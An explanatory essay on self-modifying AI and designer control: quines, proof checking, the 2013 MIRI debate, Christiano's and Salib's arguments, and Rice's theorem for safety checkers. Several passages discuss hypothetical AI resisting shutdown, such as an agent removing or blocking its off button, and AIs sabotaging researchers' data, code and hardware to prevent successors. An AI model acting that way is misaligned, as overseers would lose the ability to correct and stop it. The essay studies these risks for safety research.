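# Reasoning About the Source Code of a Self-Modifying AI, and Whether Designers Can Stay in Control

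## Programs that read and rewrite their own code

A self-modifying program changes the instructions that determine its own later behaviour. In artificial intelligence the idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. The machines it designed could then design better ones again. Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, took up the narrower question of how an AI that improves itself judges which changes to its own code are good. Some of them argue that designers who cannot follow that judgement lose control of what the system becomes. Evaluating their argument requires a few terms from logic and a clear sense of what "its own code" means for an AI system of 2026.

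### A program that contains its own text

To reason about its source code, a program needs that code as data. Usually this is dull: the program opens the file that holds its code and reads it. But it can manage without a file, by a trick that programmers call a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A quine in the strict sense prints its own source. This Python variant measures it:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
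me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, so `me` holds the exact text of all three lines. The program prints 67, its own length including the two line breaks. If the last instruction were different, both in the program and in the template, the program could search its own text for a word, or save an altered copy and run it.

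The program stores the template once and uses it twice, first as the pattern to fill in and then as the text that fills it. This avoids the endless series of copies within copies that would result if a text had to contain a full copy of itself. No computer can hold a perfect physical model of itself, because it cannot record the exact state of every atom in it. But engineers build digital computers so that anyone can predict their behaviour from far less information, mostly the source code.

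Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studied the theory of self-improving AI. Their paper *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* cites the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems as signs that a formal system's ability to reason about itself is often limited. Those results restrict what a program can conclude from its own code, but they don't prevent it from having a copy of that code.

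### Changing oneself as building a successor

Theorists usually split self-modification into two steps. The old program builds a new one, called the successor, and then gives it control of the machine. Asking whether a program should change itself then means asking whether the successor would do well if it ran on that machine, and one can inspect the successor from outside.

In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent makes one observation and picks one action, which determines both what happens outside (a robot arm moves, for example) and the agent's resulting internal state. The agent can choose to rewrite all of its code or to leave it alone, which amounts to choosing an exact copy as its successor. They contrast this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which assumes that its later versions will maximise expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes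 weighted by their probability. An agent in the newer model can't assume this. It treats its future versions as part of the environment and has to establish that they will behave well, even when they are identical to it.

A survey of the subject arrives at much the same picture by another road. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, separates ordinary self-improvement, such as a program that tunes its own settings, from recursive self-improvement, in which the system also gets better at getting better. After several rounds of the recursive kind, most of the original source code may be gone, and it is no longer clear what "self" refers to. He suggests thinking of the system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. A good deal hangs on "the same goals", because nothing in the act of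 building a successor guarantees them. (Yampolskiy also keeps the word "self-modification" for changes that merely disguise code, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Alignment writers generally use it for any change that a system makes to the code, settings or learned parameters behind its later behaviour.)

Self-modification does not necessarily lead to accelerating improvement. Yampolskiy gives the example of applying a program that makes source code run faster to its own source. The first application might yield a gain of 20%, the second 3%, and after a few more rounds there is nothing left to gain. The percentages are illustrative, but the pattern of diminishing gains is plausible. The successor's goals are not a concern in this case because it does the same job as before, only faster.

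### What it takes to prove something about a loop

Judging a successor before switching to it means establishing facts about code without running it on every possible input. A small example shows what that involves. This function divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction:

```
def divide(a, b):
    q, r = 0, a
    while r >= b:
        q, r = q + 1, r - b
    return q, r
```

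With a = 17 and b = 5, the pair (q, r) goes from (0, 17) to (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2). The loop stops there, with the result that 5 goes into 17 three times with remainder 2. A thousand tests like this would still leave infinitely many inputs untried. A proof can cover them all, but someone must first write a specification, which states exactly what property the program is supposed to have. Here the specification could be that for all whole numbers a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1, the loop ends with a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b.

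The proof rests on an invariant, a property that stays true through every step. The invariant for this loop is that a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0. The equation holds at the start because a = 0·b + a. Each pass adds 1 to q and subtracts b from r, which preserves the equation because (q + 1)·b + (r − b) = q·b + r. The value of r never drops below zero because the loop subtracts b only when r is at least as large as b. When the loop stops, r is smaller than b, which completes the second half of the specification. The loop must stop because every pass lowers r by at least 1, and a whole number that never goes below zero can fall only a finite number of times. This argument requires b ≥ 1, because if b = 0, r never falls and the loop runs forever.

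That argument was written in English for a human reader. For a machine to check it, the argument has to be put in a formal system, which is a fixed language with axioms (statements that may be assumed) and inference rules (permitted steps from old lines to new ones). A proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A proof checker is a small program that goes through the list and accepts or rejects it.

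Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker needs no insight, and the work grows roughly with the length of the proof. An unguided search has to try candidate texts one after another, and an alphabet of 50 symbols already allows about 10^170 texts of 100 symbols each. Mathematicians and theorem-proving software search far more cleverly, but they still have to come up with "a = q·b + r", and no general method always finds the right invariant. Once the invariant is known, the rest is school algebra. Improved programs are also much harder to find than to check. Yampolskiy describes a method that goes through all strings of source code up to some size and picks one that provably brings an improvement. He notes that this method is optimal in theory but computationally infeasible in practice.

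The gap is useful because it lets a system profit from a component that nobody trusts. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the suggester-verifier architecture, the agent has a safe default action for each observation, which may be as modest as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, looks for something better. It may be as clever and as opaque as one likes, but it must hand over a proposed action a together with a formal proof that

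EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

where o is the observation, f(o) is the default action and EU is expected utility. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it falls back on f(o). Since a self-modification is just another action, the same filter applies to rewrites. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility, follows nearly the same plan.

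This arrangement requires trust in the checker and the formal system, but not in the suggester. The formal system has to be sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. If someone added the false axiom "every loop ends", the checker would accept a very short proof that `divide(17, 0)` stops, because each step would follow the rules even though the conclusion was false. Fallenstein and Soares guarantee that the agent does at least as well as its default, provided that the formal system's theorems are true. Their standard example of a formal system is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which most mathematicians are content to rely on.

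### Control over a system that changes

In this debate, a designer has control of a self-modifying system if she can foresee which kinds of change the system will accept and can stop or correct it. She doesn't have to foresee each individual change, which nobody could do. Suppose a system may replace `divide` only with code that comes with a checked proof that it meets the same specification. At a billion passes a second, the loop above would need more than three centuries to divide a twenty-digit number by 1, while long division takes about twenty steps. A competent system would soon find something like long division, or a method its designer has never seen. She would still know that the new code returns the right quotient and remainder, but not how much memory it uses, because her specification does not cover memory.

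An engineer may be able to switch off a system without being able to predict its next rewrite, or may perfectly understand its rule for accepting changes and still have no way to switch it off. When AI companies describe their own position, they tend to stress their ability to stop and steer their systems. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

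Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also addressed human understanding in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 2 November. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company does not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build successive generations of models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The same report describes a risk that Anthropic, whose data on its own pace arrive late, will recognise a sharp acceleration only after the fact. That delay would make an off switch less useful, because people might learn too late that they should have used it.

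### Three layers of "own code"

The examples so far treat a program as one readable text, but an AI system in 2026 has at least three layers it might change.

The outermost layer is the harness, the ordinary program around a language model that gives it prompts, tools and memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, modifies itself at this level. The next layer is the code that trains the system's successors, which includes programs that prepare data, run the training and evaluate the result. Changing this code affects the next model but not the one now running. The innermost layer is the learned weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

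Harness and training code are written in programming languages with definite rules, so specifications, invariants and proofs apply to them in principle, just as they do to `divide`. Fallenstein and Soares have such code in mind when they call formal logic a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of future versions, though they grant that it is a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. The arithmetic that turns a model's weights into an answer is also exact, so one can state theorems about it. But no entry in the weights file corresponds to a rule or an aim that a reader could pick out, and nobody knows how to write "honest" as a condition on the numbers.

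The unreadable layer also limits what one can learn from the other two. A harness sends text to the model and acts on the reply, so a proof about the harness alone can only establish properties that hold for every possible reply, such as that the system never deletes a file outside a certain folder. An engineer may understand every line of the training code and still be unable to tell how the resulting model will behave.

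### How much of the code AI already writes

AI systems already write a large part of the two readable layers, by companies' own accounts. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the amended prospectus cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Yandex, the Russian company, says 90% of its new lines of code in November 2026 were written with the help of AI, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the 75% figure on 22 April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with the code subject to engineers' approval.

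These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic's original prospectus did not define a "contribution", which might be a line or a whole set of changes, or disclose how much of the generated code is used without human editing. Anthropic acknowledged that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. It also sells the coding tool that the figure helps promote. A company's codebase includes much besides harnesses and training programs, so none of the three shares measures how much of the code that produces AI's successors is written by AI.

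OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November follow-up to its September post, estimates how often agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, finish research work on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. These figures are also internal estimates. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

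Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. This had not happened when the company published the essay in June 2026. The present arrangement is closer to what Yampolskiy calls indirect improvement, in which people and programs build the next system together. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work and less of it writing code line by line.

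## Why control is said to require following the system's reasoning about itself

On 27 October 2013 five people met to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow there, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, explained why MIRI worked on the theory of self-modifying AI. The other three doubted parts of the explanation: Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford and now the head of Anthropic. MIRI (2014) is an edited and partly paraphrased version of the recording.

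In the 62-page transcript from MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky never lists his premises, but his remarks add up to roughly this argument:

1. What a self-modifying system does later depends on which changes to its code it accepts.
2. Which changes it accepts depends on its reasoning about that code, including what it counts as an improvement.
3. A designer who cannot follow this reasoning can neither foresee which kinds of change the system will accept nor correct a bad result.
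4. Control requires both that foresight and the ability to stop or correct the system.
5. Therefore a designer who cannot follow the system's reasoning about itself does not control what it becomes.

Hardly anyone disputes that later behaviour depends on which changes are accepted. But acceptance depends on the system's own reasoning only if nothing else can veto a change. If engineers approve every change, or a fixed program checks each one, the designer has to understand the approval process but can ignore how the system came up with the change. Yudkowsky agreed that, as in the suggester-verifier architecture, the source of a proof doesn't matter, provided it isn't a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its sandbox (the sealed-off environment it runs in) and destroy the rest of the system. The argument therefore applies only to the reasoning that decides whether a change is accepted.

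Most of the disagreement is about whether designers can correct the result of reasoning they can't follow. Engineers often repair programs they don't fully understand by noticing a wrong output and restoring an earlier version. But this works only if the fault becomes visible and the system lets them restore the old version.

Yudkowsky illustrated the second condition with the open problem of describing a self-modifying agent that keeps the code for its shutdown button through every rewrite. Steinhardt suggested a wrapper that runs any algorithm, reads an input at regular intervals, and stops as soon as it reads a 1. Yudkowsky replied that this was a property of the machine, not of the agent running on it, and that the agent would build another machine without the wrapper as soon as it could. An agent whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible, for example, has a reason to remove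 the button, because shutting down means a lower stack. Steinhardt then proposed that the agent maximise its goal subject to the constraint that the button always works. He conceded that such an agent would put a hand in the way if it could see a programmer reaching for the button. He thought the harder version of the problem was real, but that other problems had to come first.

### Errors that nothing corrects

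Whether a fault becomes visible depends on its kind. A system's algorithms stay the same when it learns a new fact, but editing them changes how it will handle everything afterwards, including later edits. This is why Yudkowsky called each self-modification a potentially critical failure. He said an error in the parts that govern self-modification could twist the system's future purpose, and Amodei replied, "Right, clearly."

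Many such errors would do little harm because the damaged system would stop working. Yudkowsky imagined a cosmic ray that flips one bit, so that an AI revises its beliefs in the opposite direction to the evidence. Its predictions fail, the healthy parts of the system can detect the fault, and if they can't, the AI stops working. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, as he put it, but not against altered goals. If a rewrite changes a tenth of what the system values, no prediction fails, and nothing in the other nine tenths reveals a mistake. An AI that maximises the number of paperclips can learn everything about paperclips without gaining a reason to make anything else.

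Steinhardt wasn't satisfied with this contrast, because designers could give a system an indirect goal, such as finding out what people want and doing that (a "meta-utility function", in the participants' language). An error about what people want would then be a false belief like any other. Yudkowsky accepted that such a design was possible, if someone explicitly built it. He guessed that getting the indirect goal right would be 10 percent of the work, and the other 90 percent would be making the rest of the AI keep that goal working throughout self-improvement.

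Steinhardt's indirect goal turns many errors of value into errors of belief, but I think it leaves the rule that defines the goal unprotected. Suppose a system learns what its users want from their answers. If it wrongly concludes that they prefer tea to coffee, their next order corrects it. But if a rewrite replaces "what users want" with "what users say yes to", every later answer fits the new rule too, and no observation counts against it. Yudkowsky made the related point that an AI trying to predict what people will approve of will also learn how to fool them, because fooling them is one of the things that produces approval.

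The argument has changed little since. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI repairing its flaws will go by its current idea of what a flaw is. Even an AI that began with something like human curiosity might decide on reflection that replacing it with a more efficient calculation of the value of information would be an upgrade.

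A goal can also be wrong from the start without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy because its goal is to make them smile and it has no other way of producing smiles. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it does that instead. Amodei and Steinhardt objected that an AI with such a brittle model of the world would be badly broken. Yudkowsky answered that its model was fine and that it had achieved its goal both before and after the change. He said the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had only seen it behave well under earlier conditions, and that he feared this kind of failure rather than failures in the AI's understanding of the world.

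Yudkowsky expected that if programmers asked the system to explain itself, the answers would be too long. In his example, someone picks one of the system's millions of current goals at random and finds gibberish. An English translation runs to five pages because it has to explain all the concepts involved. Asking why the system predicts a certain state of the world in twenty years brings another twenty pages. Amodei said the dispute seemed to centre on how hard it is to make an AI's internal workings understandable and how much effort developers will put into it. Yudkowsky allowed that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier.

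### How small errors add up

A designer might accept a small risk of a bad change if it arose only once. In a long series of changes it arises every time. Let p be the probability that one change damages the system's goals, given that all earlier changes were good. If p is the same at every step, the probability that n changes all go well is

(1 − p)^n.

If each change has a probability p = 0.001 of failing, ten changes all succeed about 99% of the time, but a thousand all succeed only about 37% of the time. For a long series, it is easier to ask how small p has to be.

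| Number of changes | Chance that all succeed if p = 0.001 | p needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | about 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000,000,000 | practically zero | about 1 in 100 billion |

The last column follows from the fact that a small total risk is close to n × p, the number of changes times the risk per change. For a total risk of 1% over a million changes, the risk per change must be about 10^−8.

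These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, so that one bad change makes the next no more or less likely to be bad. Errors could instead have a common cause. If there is a 99.9% chance that the system's method of checking changes is sound and no change ever goes wrong, and a 0.1% chance that the method has a flaw that ruins every change, then any single change still has a 0.1% chance of being bad, but the chance that a million changes all succeed is now 99.9%. The table also depends on the risk per change, p, staying constant. If p started at 0.001 and halved with each change, because every successor judged changes twice as reliably as the system before it, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%. If changes became harder to judge as the system grew more complicated, p would rise and the table would understate the total risk.

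Yudkowsky hoped that proofs would let an AI improve itself without adding a new, independent chance of error at every step, so that "at the core of self-modification, there is something that always works". One general proof covering the whole series of changes would replace a million separate risks with a single risk, that the proof rests on false assumptions or establishes the wrong property. He didn't expect anyone to prove that the AI's beliefs about the world were true.

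Benja Fallenstein illustrated the arithmetic with a thought experiment. According to MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein was then at Bristol University, working on mathematical models of human and animal behaviour, and had attended two of the institute's workshops. In an online exchange, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a whole-brain emulation of himself, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as he does. The emulated Steinhardt wants to become superintelligent and keep his values, so that he can save the world. He makes billions of mostly small edits to his own mind, using careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe.

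Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. In one, the emulation ends up with very different values or stops working. In the other, it works out how much confidence each edit requires, realises that it can't reach that level, and doesn't make a billion edits. Fallenstein knew of no way for a human to become confident enough about most of the edits except by using formally verified proofs. A convincing case that an emulation could get through many edits by ordinary reasoning would have shifted Fallenstein's position.

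Steinhardt didn't try to make that case. He agreed, with hedges, that this was roughly his view: even if human reasoning can't safely modify itself, its existence suggests that some other informal kind of reasoning could. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely, and asked how anyone would find that kind of reasoning. Neither had much evidence, because nobody has built such a mind. The thought experiment does illustrate that good intentions aren't enough, since the emulated Steinhardt starts with exactly the real one's values. But it assumes the billions of edits, and a critic can reasonably ask why an AI would need so many.

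### Christiano's reply: tens of changes, supervised by earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked with MIRI on logic, gave the most detailed reply in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He imagines an agent, A, that shares our values, estimates things as well as we do, and is considering whether to build another agent, B. A has to estimate how good the world would be with B in it, just as it estimates other quantities. If A doesn't predictably overestimate or underestimate such quantities, it will give B's existence the right weight. Christiano therefore treats the decision to modify oneself as a special case of deciding under uncertainty, including uncertainty about logical facts that one hasn't had time to work out. He expects researchers to solve most of that general problem on the way to human-level AI.

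Christiano also rejects the large values of n. He argues that bugs are not catastrophic before AI does most of the work of designing AI, and that after that point it takes relatively few changes to make the earlier work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply the system's efficiency by 1.3^10, which is more than 13, so the relevant number is in the tens, not the billions. Developers also don't have to install every small improvement as soon as they find it. If they save improvements up until the package is worth 30%, they work in the meantime at no less than 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed they would otherwise have had. Christiano therefore puts the slowdown below 25%.

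Christiano argues that ordinary software updates also consist of many small parts, yet aren't overwhelmingly likely to fail, and that failures of related changes are strongly correlated. This is his response to the objection that a thousand small edits bring a thousand chances of error, even if the package is counted as one edit. Correlation can greatly change the overall chance of failure, as the common-cause example showed. The count should also leave out edits that can't affect the system's goals. Replacing the `divide` function with long division, under the same checked specification, adds nothing to n as far as the function's answers are concerned.

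Still, for ten changes to have a 99% chance of all succeeding, p, the chance that each one fails, must be about 0.1%. If p were 1%, the chance of success would fall to 90%, which is alarming for a system that nobody could stop afterwards. The changes also continue after the thirteenfold gain, when a more capable system takes over judging them, so Christiano's small n depends on that system judging them well.

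He expects p to be small because an earlier version of the system can watch its successor. When a change brings only a modest benefit, the old version is still capable enough to listen to the new one's arguments and evaluate what it produces. He also thinks deception would be hard to hide, because even deciding when to deceive takes a calculation that someone could monitor. If the old version caught and reversed 99% of the bad changes, p would fall from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the chance of a thousand changes all succeeding would be 99%.

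This is a strong reply to the arithmetic, because (1 − p)^n treats every bad change as permanent. It is weaker against the claim that altered goals produce no visible failure, because the old version still has to recognise that something is wrong with its successor. It can compare the successor's actions with its own idea of a good result, a check the outside world doesn't provide, but only if it understands those actions and its own goals are intact. If it misses a bad change, the damaged version becomes the next supervisor.

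Christiano thinks that few errors would slip through, because such an error would have to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while optimising for something slightly different. An ordinary bug, such as writing past the end of allotted memory, doesn't normally overwrite the program's own code in a subtle and purposeful way unless an attacker has arranged it, and AI design generally has no attacker. An unexpected situation is also unlikely to disable several supervising systems at once. Some safe designs may be nearly identical to dangerous ones, but developers can choose designs that aren't.

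The best counterexample is Yudkowsky's AI that aims to produce smiling faces. It has no bug and hides nothing, and it behaves well as long as making people happy is the only way to make them smile. An error in the goal can therefore go unnoticed without any concealment, simply because it doesn't affect behavior yet. How often such errors occur in real systems is an empirical question that neither Christiano's general experience with software nor Yudkowsky's invented example settles.

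Christiano's last reply is that designers can delegate the problem to the AI. He argues that an AI that reasons as well as people do can also assess the reliability of a design as well as people do. If safe self-modification demands very high confidence, a careful AI will see that and hold back. That might leave it behind less careful competitors. Research done in advance could save it some time, but he doubts it would save much. Karnofsky made a similar argument in 2013. He agreed that the problems were extremely hard, and for that reason he wanted to wait until better AI provided the tools to work on them and a way to run experiments.

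The trouble with delegation is that the argument starts by assuming an agent A that already shares our values and makes well-calibrated estimates. If designers have such an agent, they can leave a great deal to it, including the question of what to change next. If they are mistaken about having one, they are delegating to a system that will keep the wrong goals stable. Christiano knows that he is making this assumption. He is arguing about what safety research should prioritize, and he would rather put the effort into other parts of the problem. His reply implies that designers might stay in control without following every version's reasoning, as long as they had good grounds for trusting the first version.

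### Opaque parts and opaque decisions

Amodei and Steinhardt questioned whether designers need to see this far into the system. Amodei gave the example of image-recognition programs. Nobody can say exactly what goes on inside them, but he doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely for containing one. The AI might well understand such a module and its limitations, and be able to build others. He asked at what level the designers of a system with, say, eighty modules have to start thinking about its overall goals.

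Yudkowsky's answer was closer to Amodei's view than the tone of the conversation suggests. He was basically happy to include a learning algorithm in a safe AI if it was well understood, only formed beliefs, and made no decisions. He became nervous when an opaque process produced policies, and much more so when those policies covered changes to the system itself. He said fifty more years of research might make something useful of a system like that, but it scared him.

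Steinhardt thought that prediction could often take the place of transparency. We get along with other people even though their concepts are not transparent to us. The chess computer Deep Blue wasn't particularly transparent either, but everyone could be confident that it wouldn't build an army of tiny robots. Yudkowsky replied that people share the same brain structures and grow up with a common language, and that Deep Blue could only reason about a chessboard. He seems right about Deep Blue. If it had been less narrow, people would have needed to understand it to be so confident. The comparison with other people is harder to dismiss, because a designer might foresee, without looking inside a system, which kinds of change it accepts.

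Amodei also suggested that badly designed AIs might mostly fail before they became dangerous, because the bad design would give them a poor understanding of the world as well as bad goals. Yudkowsky accepted that safety and competence are correlated, since a system has to work in order to be safe, but he held that an unsafe system can still work.

Both sides were discussing designs in which a readable core makes the decisions and opaque modules supply it with information. But in a language model with a harness, the learned weights interpret the request, propose the change to the code, and often judge whether the change is any good. Yudkowsky's reassurance about opaque modules doesn't apply to such a system, because the opaque part is making decisions about self-modification, though that doesn't show that the system is dangerous. A designer who wants to follow the decision has to look for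 it in the weights or move it somewhere else, for instance into a separate program that can reject changes.

### Whether an AI would choose to change itself

Everything so far assumes that a capable AI would modify itself if it could. Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja (2024), in *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement*, summarise the usual reason: whatever a system's goal is, it will achieve that goal more easily if it first becomes more capable. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this overlooks something. As Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues, a more capable successor threatens the AI that builds it in the same way that a more capable AI threatens people. (He uses words such as "fear" and "want" for AI systems but says that nothing depends on taking them literally.)

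Salib gives the example of an AI trained with rewards for making paperclips. It has come to pursue bending metal into the shape of a paperclip, which coincided with the reward throughout training. It now trains a successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient than bending them, and comes to pursue casting. The successor does better by the reward, but it is a disaster for the first AI's actual goal, because it is powerful and pursues something else. The first AI can't simply copy its goal into the successor, because it can't identify that goal in its own weights. In effect, Salib applies the control argument to the AI itself, which has good reason not to build a successor because it can't follow what that successor will become.

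Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. Of the six possible orders, three lead straight to maximal self-improvement, because the AI can align its successors before it has any reason to stop. In the other three, it pauses until it has solved alignment. Salib considers one of these three by far the most likely, in which the AI first recognises the risk, then becomes able to improve itself, and only later solves alignment. His reason is that most people can understand the risk, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

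*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues instead that AIs which can improve themselves probably will, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more intelligence. *If Anyone Builds It* gives no further argument on this point, so it doesn't answer Salib, who knows this reason but thinks a stronger one outweighs it. A better answer is that his example depends on retraining. An AI that rewrites its harness or speeds up a library function doesn't change its weights, and it can inspect the new code before using it. Salib calls one such milder change, faster hardware, relatively limited and low-risk, though he adds that a large gain in speed alone might alter a system's priorities. An AI that shared his caution could still make a long series of changes that it considered safe, and designers would still want to know how it chose them.

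Salib also concedes that an AI that solved alignment, in the sense of binding successors to its own goals, would have no reason left to hold back, whether or not people liked those goals. He concedes too that people may push ahead regardless. In 2026 companies direct AI agents to write code for the next models, so an agent's own incentives matter only to the extent that it can act on them. Even if it could, its designers might not be reassured, since Salib imagines cautious AIs corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code and damaging their hardware to stop them from building something more powerful.

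## What a proof about a program can and cannot establish

A designer who hands the decision about rewrites to a separate program needs that program to tell safe changes from unsafe ones. No program can do this correctly for every proposed rewrite, for a reason that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice worked out in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine in finitely many steps, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, that is, on which output (if any) it gives for each input. Returning the right quotient and remainder is a semantic property of `divide`, but having fewer than ten lines is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

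To see why, suppose somebody had written a perfect checker, `is_safe`, which takes the text of a program and always returns the correct answer. Take one program that is known to be safe and one that is known to be unsafe, and combine them:

```
def contrary(x):
    if is_safe(my_source):
        return unsafe_program(x)
    return safe_program(x)
```

Here `my_source` is the complete text of the new program, including the checker, which the program can obtain by the quine trick. If `is_safe` returns True, `contrary` does what the unsafe program does on every input, so the checker is wrong. If it returns False, `contrary` behaves like the safe program, so the checker is wrong in this case too. Therefore no checker can correctly classify every program.

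Banning programs that contain the checker would not help. A program could take a whole number and give a harmless answer, unless the number is even, greater than 2 and not the sum of two primes, in which case it deletes the user's files. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. A perfect checker would have to settle every question of this kind.

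So any checker must sometimes approve an unsafe program, reject a safe one or run forever. The suggester-verifier architecture allows its checker to reject some safe programs. If the checker finds no proof that `contrary` is safe, it returns False. `contrary` then does what the safe program does, so the system has lost one contrived but harmless rewrite.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, as the proof about `divide` illustrates. A self-modifying system can stick to rewrites that can be proved safe and avoid programs whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture.

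Steinhardt and Fallenstein agreed on this in their online exchange in 2013. Steinhardt imagined a program that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its picture of the world and calculates a utility. It may replace its method of choosing actions only if, from some point on, the new method always yields more utility than the old one. He suspected that no algorithm could decide this for every possible method. Fallenstein proved it using the same structure as `contrary`. The new method runs the checker on itself. If the checker approves, the new method copies the old one, so the utilities are equal and the requirement fails. If the checker disapproves, the new method uses a method that really is better, so the requirement holds.

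Neither Steinhardt nor Fallenstein thought undecidability was a serious obstacle. Steinhardt pointed out that the AI chooses the new method, so it can choose one that is easy to reason about, such as one from a class for which an algorithm always finds the answer. Requiring a proof would exclude methods that are safe but not provably safe, but he didn't find that very restrictive. Fallenstein said that people who think the halting problem makes program analysis impossible are misinformed, and explained that MIRI's worry came from Löb's theorem, which limits how far a system can trust its own proofs, and not from undecidability.

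### Will it stay safe after a rewrite?

In the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can answer either of two questions about a sufficiently general AI. The static question is whether a fixed system is safe, and the dynamic question is whether a safe system will still be safe after it rewrites itself.

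The static half relies on classical theorems. Rice's theorem covers programs with unlimited inputs. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, so an AI may be safe even though the formal system contains no proof of it. Real computers are finite, and in principle one could check a single machine by going through all its states, but a gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 of them. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement holds on all finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be at once sound (it certifies only safe systems), complete (it certifies all of them) and fast. That is correct, and engineers who require proofs already accept that some safe systems will go uncertified.

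For the dynamic question, number all programs and write φ_x for the function that program x computes. Let P be the set of functions that count as safe, and let Φ be the rewriting rule, which takes the number of a program and returns the number of its successor. The main theorem concerns the set

PRESERVE = {x : φ_x is in P if and only if φ_Φ(x) is in P},

which contains the programs that are safe both before and after the rewrite, together with those that are unsafe both before and after. No algorithm can decide which programs belong to PRESERVE if the following assumptions hold:

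- Φ is computable and gives every program a successor.
- If two programs compute the same function, so do their successors.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- The rewrite makes at least one safe program unsafe.

The proof is short. By the second assumption, membership in PRESERVE depends only on what a program computes, so it is a semantic property. It is also non-trivial, because the program without output belongs to PRESERVE and the safe program that the rewrite makes unsafe does not. Rice's theorem therefore applies. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes the result as Rice's theorem "one level up".

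The assumption about programs that compute the same function is strong. A language model that edits its own harness reads the harness's text, including the comments, so it may make different changes to two harnesses that behave identically. The theorem does not cover this kind of rewriting.

The preprint also draws a corollary that would matter more to designers but does not follow: no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next rewrite. PRESERVE also includes unsafe programs that stay unsafe, and they may be the only source of the difficulty. They are the only source in the preprint's own example, where a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rewrite removes the output for every input except 0, so no successor is safe. If the current program is known to be safe, an algorithm can therefore always answer correctly that it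 will not stay safe.

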